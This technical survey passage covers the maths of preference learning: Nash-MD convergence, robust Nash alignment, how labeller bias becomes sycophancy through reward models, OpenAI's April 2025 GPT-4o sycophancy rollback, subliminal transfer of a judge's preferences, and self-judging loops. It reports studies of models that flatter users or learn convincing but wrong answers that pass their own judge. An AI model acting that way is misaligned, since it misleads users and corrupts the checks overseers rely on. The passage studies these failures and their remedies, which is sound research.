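For policies written as tables of probabilities, any positive penalty β is enough in theory for Nash-MD to converge to the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 therefore takes about 80,000 steps with β = 0.1 and 8 million with β = 0.01. This is a worst case, and training may converge much faster.

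In a text-summarisation experiment, the version of Nash-MD whose blended opponent gave the starting model a weight of 0.125 did best. A large language model preferred its summaries to those from pure self-play 59% of the time. This is only modest evidence for the blend, because the researchers hadn't tuned each method separately.

Language models store their behaviour in shared internal numbers, not in a table, and this makes convergence harder to prove. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study ordinary self-play under a more realistic description of the policy. Their proof that the latest policy converges requires

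$$\beta m \ge G^2$$

Here $G$ limits how much the policy can change when its parameters change slightly, and $m$ measures the strength of the training signal while a better policy still exists. If $m$ is small, the model may barely learn even though an opponent could easily beat it.

With the constants that Tiapkin and colleagues derive for a simple table of answers, the condition can hold only if β is above 1. A penalty that strong lets training change the odds between two answers by a factor of less than 2.7, so the proof covers only training that hardly changes the model. Most runs in their experiments used a β of 0.01 or less.

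The paper leaves open whether the condition reflects a real instability or a weakness of the proof. In its test on rock, paper, scissors with β = 0.01, ordinary self-play got temporarily worse during training, but so did the paper's own method. Since any positive penalty is enough for tables, the exact condition is probably too strict, though the instability it guards against is real.

One remedy is to train in rounds of self-play and add a second penalty for moving away from the previous round's result. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has weight β, and the extra penalty has weight β/η, where η now sets the strength of that penalty. The total weight, $\beta(1 + 1/\eta)$, can be large enough to make each round stable even when β is small. As the rounds converge, the previous result and the new one become almost identical, and the extra penalty disappears. The model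 therefore ends at the equilibrium for the original β, without being held close to the starting model.

In practice, Tiapkin and colleagues' method, Nash Prox, replaces the rounds with a slowly moving average of past versions. They trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a smaller Gemma model as the judge and a larger one for the final evaluation. Nash Prox won 53% of comparisons against an online version of DPO and 56% against ordinary self-play. These figures exclude the roughly 40% of comparisons in which the larger judge changed its verdict when the order of the responses changed. Counting those as ties would give win rates of about 52% and 54%. Any bias towards the Gemma family would mostly cancel out, because all the models compared came from the same model, but a bias towards particular features that both judges shared could still affect the results.

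Optimistic multiplicative weights needs no penalty. It uses the latest win rates to predict the opponent's next move, which counteracts the outward drift. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that it converges to the unpenalised equilibrium after an initial period of swings, provided that some equilibrium gives every answer some probability. The equal mixture of X, Y and Z meets this condition, but few real prompts would, since most possible answers are nonsense. They present removing the penalty as a gain in accuracy, because a penalty shifts the equilibrium. With a biased judge, reaching the exact equilibrium can be harmful. In the two-answer example with $s = 0.4$, a model at the unpenalised equilibrium would never give the better answer, whereas with β = 0.1 it would still give it 12% of the time.

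### Guarantees against a wrong table

All of these methods treat the table as correct. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, instead look for a policy that does well against every table close to the estimated one. If $\hat p$ is the estimated win probability for a pair and $p$ is a possible true value, they allow every table for which

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[ p \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p} \right] \le \rho$$

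The developer chooses the budget ρ. Undoing the bias that created the cycle means changing one pair from 40–60 back to 60–40, which requires a budget of 0.08. In the two-answer example, undoing a bias of 0.2 also requires 0.08, and undoing a bias of 0.4 requires 0.34.

The algorithm has four players. The first is the policy the developer wants, and the second is an opponent that tries to beat it. The third alters the table to hurt the policy, and the fourth sets a penalty on those alterations and raises it when they exceed the budget. All four update together, using the same kind of anticipation as optimistic multiplicative weights.

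For small tables, the researchers prove that the policy averaged over training approaches the best worst-case result, up to a remaining error. Under their assumptions, this error can be ρ/(4β) or more unless a technical condition holds. Their first experiment used β = 0.05. At that value, ρ = 0.2 gives a possible error of 1, the full range of a win rate. They state that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees.

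The experimental results are still encouraging. In 60 artificial games, each with a cycle of three answers and one very narrow margin, training with ρ = 0.2 raised the worst-case value by 0.031 compared with the same training on a fixed table. The value improved in all 60 games, and the method closed 96% of the gap to the best possible result. On a task of summarising online posts, Ahmed and colleagues compared their method with Nash-MD using three outside language models as judges. The robust policy won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of six tests and 49% in the sixth. These results show that the policy performs better when the judge changes, but they can't show that it is protected against biases that all the judges share.

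Too large a budget can also do harm. Policies trained with ρ = 0.4 did worse on average than the fixed-table baseline when the possible error was only 0.05 or 0.1. The method also accounts only for the error's possible size, not its direction. Suppose the biased judge picks the better of two answers 30% of the time instead of 70%, and the developer sets ρ = 0.34, just large enough to include the true preference. Without a KL penalty, the robust policy gives the better answer about 29% of the time. This improves on ordinary Nash learning, which would never give the better answer, but the robust policy still gives the worse answer most of the time.

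The budget covers all the pairs together, so it can cover a few large errors more easily than a widespread mild bias. Suppose four of eight equally good answers have headings, and the judge prefers an answer with headings to one without 60% of the time instead of 50%. This changes 16 pairs and requires a budget of 0.33. With 100 answers, half of them with headings, the same bias changes 2,500 pairs and requires a budget of 51. A budget of 0.2 could therefore cover the complete reversal of two close contests but not this slight preference for headings.

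Another approach limits the share of bad records instead of the distance between tables. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker has arbitrarily altered a share ε of the preference data, where ε is below one half. They measure the result by the Nash gap, the total that the agents could gain if each changed its behaviour alone. The gap grows roughly in proportion to ε if the data cover every relevant situation well, and with $\sqrt{ε}$ if they cover only an equilibrium and one agent's departures from it at a time.

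These results apply to several agents that act over many steps, and they assume that the unaltered verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out cycles. The methods for finding an equilibrium would also take too long to run, so the researchers offer a faster method for finding a weaker kind of equilibrium. The bounds are useful only when the altered share is small, and a judge's systematic bias can affect a large share of the data. In the two-answer example, a bias of 0.2 changes at least a fifth of the verdicts. The bound multiplies the square root of that share, which is at least about 0.45, by factors that grow with the number of agents and the length of the task, so it would allow almost any outcome.

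## How a labeller's bias passes into the trained model

Many developers fit a reward model to labellers' verdicts and then train the policy on the reward model's scores, so a labeller's bias must pass through both steps to change the trained model. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens, using sycophancy as their example. They start with the second step and examine how a given set of scores affects the policy's behaviour.

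### From scores to behaviour

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. As the first section explained, training with a KL penalty weights each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/β}$. The average of $g$ therefore changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{start}}\left(g,\, e^{r/β}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\left[e^{r/β}\right]}$$

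By the covariance theorem, agreement becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weights is positive, meaning that, among the starting model's answers, those that agree tend to have larger weights than those that correct. The theorem holds for any behaviour that can be measured as a number, such as an answer's length.

For a yes-or-no behaviour the formula is simpler. If $p$ is the share of starting answers that agree, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the share changes by

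$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose 30% of the starting answers agree with the false belief, and the reward model gives 1 to every agreeing answer and 0.5 to every correcting one. With β = 0.5, agreeing answers have a weight of $e^2 = 7.39$ and correcting answers a weight of $e^1 = 2.72$. The agreeing share rises by 0.21 × 4.67 / 4.12 = 0.24, from 30% to about 54%. Equivalently, training adds the reward gap divided by β, here 1, to the log-odds of agreeing.

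| Starting share that agrees | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 41% | 54% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has little of that behaviour to amplify, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. The second row shows that this protects the model only while optimisation is fairly weak. At β = 0.1, a behaviour that started in one answer in a hundred ends up in most answers.

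When β is large, the change in agreement is approximately $\text{Cov}_{\text{start}}(g, r)/β$. Agreement then increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, however the scores are otherwise distributed. In the example with β = 5, the approximation gives 0.21 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points, which matches the table.

Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can outweigh the averages. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement rises when β is large and falls when β is small. The reverse can also happen. Suppose half the starting answers agree, every correction scores 1, and agreeing answers score 0 except for one in twenty, which scores 3. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers average 0.15. At β = 1 the agreeing share falls to 42%, but at β = 0.5 it rises to 74%, nearly all of it from the rare high-scoring answers.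 A developer who tested this reward model with a short, cautious training run would wrongly conclude that a longer run would also reduce agreement.

### From verdicts to scores

A reward model learns how agreement compares with correction only from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects. Shapira and colleagues summarise the labellers' preferences on these pairs with a mixed-pair bias statistic:

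$$B = \text{average over mixed pairs of } \ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}$$

If the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, $B$ equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. Labellers who choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time would produce the gap of 0.5 in the example.

$B$ combines favouritism with quality. Suppose corrections deserve to win 73% of mixed pairs, a quality lead of 1 in log-odds. To produce the gap of 0.5, labellers would need to favour agreement by 1.5. If they favour it by 0.8, $B$ is −0.2 and training still makes agreement rarer. With β = 0.5, the share of agreeing responses falls from 30% to 22%, whereas with impartial labellers it would have fallen to 5%. A developer who checked only whether sycophancy had increased would miss the effect of the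 bias.

Labellers may prefer an answer that agrees with the user, whichever side of a debate the user is on. Balancing the training data between opposing opinions therefore doesn't remove this bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a labeller might prefer an answer that supports a user's mistaken belief over one that corrects it. The labeller may find the supportive answer kinder, even without sharing the belief. Or the labeller may share the belief and think the correction is wrong. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They haven't tested this conjecture.

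### Why a majority for agreement may not be enough

Labellers can prefer agreeing answers to corrections in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that scores agreeing answers lower on average. Suppose four-fifths of agreeing answers are mild, and each beats a correction 70% of the time. The other fifth encourage the user to do something dangerous, and each beats a correction only once in a thousand comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 56% of the time. But the reward model learns score differences as log-odds, and these average 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (−6.91), or about −0.70, because a near-certain loss shifts the average much more than a 70% win rate does.

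Weak optimisation reduces agreement, as the mean-reward condition predicts. With β = 10, the share of agreeing answers falls from 30% to 29.4%. But once β is below about 4.9, agreement increases, and with β = 1 it reaches 44%. This is because stronger optimisation nearly eliminates the dangerous agreeing answers, and the mild ones that remain score higher than the corrections. The same reversal would occur in the general construction that Shapira and colleagues use for their proof, where all corrections have the same score. So in theory, a majority preference for agreement isn't enough to guarantee that training increases agreement, but relying on this exception in practice would be risky.

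### What the reward model adds

A real reward model doesn't fit the verdicts perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive $B$ still produces a reward gap in favour of agreement if $B$ is large enough compared with the fitting error. If all win probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are wrong by 3 percentage points on average, $B$ must exceed 0.33 for this result to apply, which corresponds to a 58% preference for agreement. In one of their examples, $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward slightly favours corrections. The preferences in that example form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent.

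A reward model can also rely on a feature more than its labellers did. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 human comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one answer had list-style formatting, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. The researchers then took four reward models trained on this data and tested them on pairs of answers rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. Averaged over five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's choices. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs.

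The results were different for sycophancy. The reward models and people each chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, though often on different pairs. Three language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time (1.1 to 1.7 in log-odds). Replacing human labellers with a language model could therefore make this bias worse. But people judged only 100 pairs per feature. The sycophancy in the published example is also mostly flattery ("your insightful question"), so the result may not apply to endorsing false claims.

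Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, traced an artificial bias from the preference labels to the trained policy. Their models recommended one of two jobs to each person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers changed a growing share of the labels to favour the job that matched the stereotype for the person's gender. They then fitted ordinary reward models and trained policies on the highest-scoring answers. Stereotyped recommendations became much more common as the injected bias increased. The policies also made more stereotyped film recommendations, although the training for this task had not involved films.

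### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They took questions from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added either a suggested wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first reply ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to correct errors. Three reward models then scored all 128 answers.

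Agreeing answers had a higher average score than correcting answers on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous reply. The average effect of training depends on this share, the sizes of the score gaps, and how often the starting model agrees.

The different instructions may have changed style as well as agreement, since a model told to support the user may also sound warmer or hedge less. The researchers concede that the reward models may have been responding to style, and they didn't control for length. The prompts also include "What is your favorite color?", where the user's suggestion of blue can hardly be a false belief. The 30–40% is therefore only a rough estimate of how often these reward models favour agreement itself.

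To see whether the gap predicts behaviour, the researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This is another way of optimising against a reward, with larger $N$ meaning stronger optimisation. They prove a matching covariance result:

$$\text{change in the average of } g = N\,\text{Cov}_{\text{start}}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

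Here $U$ is the share of starting answers that score no higher than the answer in question, so only the order of the scores matters. In the worked example, best-of-4 selection gives an agreeing answer unless all four candidates are corrections, which happens $0.7^4$ or 24% of the time. The agreeing share therefore rises from 30% to 76%, and it would rise by the same amount if the reward gap were 0.01 instead of 0.5.

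The experiment used a version of Llama 3 that had not yet gone through preference training. As $N$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Some correlation between the gap and this change was likely, because the same reward model was used to measure the gap and select the answers. But the gap was measured on instructed answers from different models, and it still predicted the direction of change for ordinary answers.

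A version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from. This fits the theory but doesn't test it well, because the comparison was between two existing models and did not vary the bias in the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

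The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had earlier blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

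The covariance theorem suggests how several small changes could produce such a visible one. Under weak optimisation, the covariances of the separate reward signals add, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.4 lower than corrections and user feedback scores them 0.6 higher. Sycophancy decreases as long as user feedback has less than 40% of the total weight, and increases above that. A developer could raise the weight from 10% to 35% without increasing sycophancy, then pass 40% with one more small adjustment.

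Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, a bias towards agreement should be strongest in this arrangement. The GPT-4o case can't confirm this, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a test that separates their effects.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small trial with real users also seemed positive. Such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, so this one probably shared a bias with the new reward signal and was unlikely to reveal it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

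On the evening of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm and started the full rollback the next day. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

### The smallest correction

One way to prevent such a shift is to subtract a penalty $λ$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues ask for the policy that is closest, in KL divergence, to the normally trained one while agreeing no more often than the starting model. They prove that there is exactly one, and that the following penalty produces it:

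$$λ = \max\left\{0,\; β \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, $m_1/m_0$ is $e$ and β is 0.5, so $λ$ is 0.5. The penalty exactly cancels the reward gap, and the agreeing share stays at 30%. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount of reward, so the penalty doesn't change how the policy ranks agreeing answers against each other, or corrections against each other. Most of what the policy learns from the reward model should therefore remain intact.

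The correction only prevents an increase, so a developer who thinks 30% is too high would need a larger penalty. Calculating a separate $λ$ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers propose a single $λ$ for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps the average from rising but allows increases on some prompts if decreases on others offset them.

The penalty also depends on a detector that can tell whether an answer agrees with the user. Agreement is hard to detect when an answer only hints at support or leaves out inconvenient facts. The developer must also know which of the user's beliefs are false, because otherwise the penalty would discourage the model from confirming true ones too.

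Detector errors matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose the detector catches 90% of agreeing answers in the worked example and wrongly flags 10% of corrections. With β = 0.5 and the same penalty, 35% of the trained model's answers agree, not far above the target of 30%. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.1, 88% agree, and most of these are answers the detector misses. Even an unlimited penalty would leave the figure at about 88%, because it never applies to those answers.

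Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction on a trained model. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. Gaebler and colleagues have since tested a similar penalty in training, on three models with 12 to 20 billion parameters. Each model rated the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. As the penalty increased, the difference between the two ratings shrank considerably in all three models and also shrank for a kind of text that wasn't in the training data.

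The detector compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, so it could distinguish sycophancy from sincere agreement. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because of errors in the detector's scores. The researchers selected training answers from fixed sets of candidates, which gave the policy little chance to find the detector's weaknesses. The result is encouraging for mild optimisation but doesn't show how well the penalty would work under long reinforcement learning.

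An alternative is to remove agreement from the reward model's internal calculations. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried this with five reward models and four sets of questions, by deleting a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreement from disagreement. In 12 of the 20 tests, this significantly reduced how often a user's suggestion overturned a reward model's correct preference, but in one test the rate rose from 76% to 89%. A signal that represents agreement well for one reward model or subject may therefore not do so for another.

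### A bias on some prompts only

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, asks how much damage a judge can do if it is biased only on a fixed set of prompts, which makes up a share α of all prompts. There are two possible versions of the truth. They differ only on this set, where the better answer in one version is the worse answer in the other. On these prompts, the judge picks the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in the first version and ½ − ε in the second. On all other prompts, it picks either answer with probability ½.

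Let γ be the value lost by using the policy that suits the wrong version. Gaikwad proves that, after $n$ verdicts, any method of learning has an expected loss in at least one version of no less than

$$\frac{γ}{4}\,e^{-nακ}, \qquad κ = 4ε\,\text{artanh}(2ε)$$

With a slice of 5% and ε = 0.1, this minimum is 17% of γ after 100 verdicts, 0.4% after 1,000, and practically zero after 10,000. The formula by itself therefore doesn't justify the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

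Taken literally, however, the assumptions lead to a much worse result. Suppose answer A is better in the first version, where the judge picks the better answer 60% of the time. In the second version, B is better and the judge picks the better answer 40% of the time, so it again picks A 60% of the time. The verdicts look the same in both versions, so a developer can't tell which one is true, however many verdicts they collect. If a mistake causes the same loss in both versions, the expected loss in one of them is at least half of γ.

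This also casts doubt on Gaikwad's second result, that a developer who can identify the affected prompts needs only a limited number of verdicts. In the example, about 4,600 verdicts would supposedly reduce the loss to 1% of γ. The proposed method takes a majority vote among verdicts on those prompts, but the majority would favour A in both versions. The developer would also have to know which way the judge was biased, which they can't learn from the judge's verdicts.

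In practice, a reward model trained on accurate verdicts elsewhere may apply what it has learned to the biased slice, which might help. The assumptions exclude this possibility because, under them, the other verdicts contain no information. Gaikwad describes a simulation for studying the problem but reports no results from it.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

In the covariance theorem, training on one prompt has no effect on the answers to another. But a language model uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, so a judge's verdicts on one subject can change what the model says about an unrelated one.

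*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A neutral seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote sequences of numbers, and a second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, chose which sequences it preferred. The researchers trained the neutral model on these preferences and then asked it to choose its favourite animal from a list of five. Although none of the sequences mentioned animals, the model's stated preference usually moved towards the judge's favourite.

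The table shows the difference between models trained on the judge's preferences and models trained on the same preferences reversed. The paper doesn't state the unit, but the figures are probably percentage points of probability. For the second round, the trained models wrote new sequences and the judge assessed them. One set of models was trained with DPO, and the other was trained to imitate the preferred sequences (or the rejected ones, when the preferences were reversed).

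| Animal | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | Imitation, round 1 | Imitation, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 13.3 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Lion | 13.2 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Over repeated rounds, the effect strengthened with imitation but weakened with DPO for all three animals. The paper's summary says that the effect strengthens, which is true only for imitation. Under DPO, the effect was weakest for pandas. In the first round, the model trained on the judge's preferences favoured pandas more than the model trained on the reversed preferences did on only 52% of questions, compared with 96% for lions.

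Whether a judge's bias passes into the model also depends on how the judge's preferences are measured. In the main experiment, the researchers calculated how much the instruction to love an animal changed the probability that the judge gave to each sequence. When they instead had the same judge choose between two sequences in words, as developers usually do, the expected effect disappeared. The model trained on the judge's choices favoured the target animal more than a model trained on the reversed choices did on only 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the shift was mostly in the wrong direction. Results were mixed when the judge had been trained to love the animal, not just instructed to.

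Subtracting a neutral judge's probabilities also magnifies the bias, because it removes everything the two judges have in common. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, kept the common part, which accounted for at least 96% of the judges' effect on the scores in their design. They used reinforcement learning to train two models, each with one to two billion parameters, on lists of numbers or invented words. The trained model picked up the judge's preference in 18 of 48 settings.

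Their explanation extends the covariance idea to a model's shared internal numbers. A judge's preference for an animal passes to the model if the judge tends to give higher scores to lists that also make the model favour that animal when it learns to write them. In two settings, the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourite animals. The transfer disappeared, although the models changed just as much overall.

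The effects were small. Models trained under opposing judges typically differed by about 7% in the relative odds of two animal names, and the animal named in the models' answers shifted in only two settings. Kim and Choi also tested judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the model's preferences had moved in the judge's direction in four of twelve settings and in the opposite direction in two.

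No transfer was detected in any individual setting when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model. The same preference led different models to favour different lists, and those lists no longer moved the trained model in a consistent direction. So far, the risk appears greatest when the judge starts as a copy of the model it is training.

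## When a model is trained on its own verdicts

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them and trains on its own scores. This requires few human verdicts, and the model's judging can improve along with its answers, whereas a frozen reward model stays the same. But the same gap in the model's knowledge can cause an error in an answer and keep the model from noticing it when scoring that answer.

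### The self-rewarding loop

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on its own verdicts. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each from 0 to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the winner and loser of a pair for DPO. After training on 3,964 such pairs, the improved model answered and judged the next batch of prompts, which produced another 6,942 pairs.

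After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the outside judge. The model's own judgments also agreed with human rankings more often, rising from 78.7% of pairs to 81.7%, although the loop included no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows judging instructions better.

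These results leave room for doubt. People had written the answers in the ranking test, so the 81.7% doesn't measure how well the model judged its own answers. The model's answers grew to 2.3 times their original length, and GPT-4 and the model may both have rated them higher for their length. Scores for maths, coding and reasoning rose only from 3.8 to 4.2 out of ten. Yuan and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to exploit its own judging, and later experiments have shown that it can.

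A model that miscalculates 17 × 6 as 112 will write 112 and then mark it correct. Its errors as a judge therefore fall on the answers it is most likely to write. As in self-play, a bonus for the model's own answers would cancel out because every answer would receive it, but a bias towards answers the model rates as plausible would not.

A judge can also accept a mistake it wouldn't have made itself if it only checks whether a finished answer looks right.

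### More convincing, no more correct

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's verdicts can drift from the truth. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without seeing the correct solutions. It was then trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. A program compared the model's final answers with the official ones, but the results of this check were not used in training.

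Zhou deliberately made the task hard by turning off the model's reasoning and asking for only a final answer with a short trace. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three training runs, while accuracy stayed close to 20%. The gap between the two grew from 51 points to 73.5, so more than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training.

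Zhou tested whether the answers or the judge had changed by having the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44% and 93%. The accepted answers were neatly laid out but had wrong arithmetic. They had become shorter on average, so length doesn't explain the increase.

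As a control, Zhou repeated the training but rewarded answers that matched the official solution. Accuracy rose by three points and the gap changed by less than one. With the judge's rewards, the pass rate rose by 14 points in this comparison and accuracy didn't change. This is good evidence that the judge's rewards caused the inflation. The control also shows that even perfect rewards could add little accuracy in this format, so the flat accuracy under the judge's rewards is less striking than the rise in the pass rate.

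The replicator equation that Rad and colleagues derived does not predict this result because it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Before training, the judge accepted right answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones. If that difference had held, the equation predicts that wrong answers would have died out. But training replaced wrong answers that the judge rejected with wrong answers that it accepted. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the difference shrank to 6 points.

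This doesn't happen with every imperfect checker. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on training with incomplete software tests, which pass some faulty programs. In all three model families tested, the share of falsely accepted programs did not grow during training. One plausible reason is that a test runs the program, so a convincing presentation can't influence it.

Self-judging doesn't always inflate the pass rate. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, while accuracy didn't change significantly. The other two runs showed no inflation. A Llama model drifted less than Qwen, probably because it was a strict judge that initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

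### How large the gap can be

The gap depends on three quantities. Let $A$ be the policy's accuracy, FP the judge's false-positive rate and FN its false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge passes the right answers it doesn't reject and the wrong answers it accepts by mistake:

$$\text{pass rate} = A(1-\text{FN}) + (1-A)\,\text{FP}$$

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives

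$$\text{gap} = (1-A)\,\text{FP} - A\,\text{FN}$$

Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 19 of the correct answers and 72 of the 80 wrong ones. The pass rate is 91%, and the gap between the pass rate and the model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.71.

Even if the judge accepts everything, the gap can't exceed $1-A$, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. This ceiling is therefore true by definition at any given moment, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiment shows how close training came to the ceiling. With accuracy at 20.2%, the largest possible gap was 79.8 points, and the measured gap was 73.5.

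When Zhou let the models reason normally, they were right 76% to 88% of the time and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the model was right 89% of the time and the judge's pass rate was four points below the true accuracy. The main result therefore doesn't describe an ordinary model on easy questions.

But a small gap doesn't prove the judge is good. In one run with normal reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, and the gap was small because there were few wrong answers. Harder tasks produce more wrong answers. A small Qwen model that reasoned normally solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and the gap was already 27.5 points before training.

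### Why a panel of judges didn't help

An obvious remedy is to use other judges. Zhou showed the trained model's answers to larger Qwen models and to models from Meta and Google. The table covers one training run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 8B | 48% | 57% |
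| Gemma 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

Although the policy had trained only on its own verdicts, its mistakes had become more convincing to every other judge. The effect on Llama was fairly small in this run. A panel that required unanimous agreement still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and this was the mildest of three runs, which averaged 65%.

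The panel failed mostly because each judge was too lenient for a unanimous vote to filter out much. Even if the three judges had made their errors independently, they would all have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 48%, of the wrong answers. Zhou describes the failure as a blind spot that the judges share, and their errors did coincide more often than chance would predict.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73% across three runs on the smaller set of questions. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that wasn't used to compute the reward accepted 56% of wrong answers before this training and 85% after it. Accuracy didn't change.

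### Making the judge answer first

The judge's original instructions told it to be strict and to solve the problem independently. But it had to keep its reply short and give the score before the explanation, so it may have scored many answers without working out the problem. A firmer instruction to recompute the answer and reject when in doubt helped only a little, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers.

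Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate throughout. Hiding the candidate worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

When this verdict served as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The model's accuracy again stayed roughly flat, so the fix prevented the inflation but did not make the model better at maths.

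When a judge works out its own answer, only mistakes that it shares get through, so

$$\text{FP} \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

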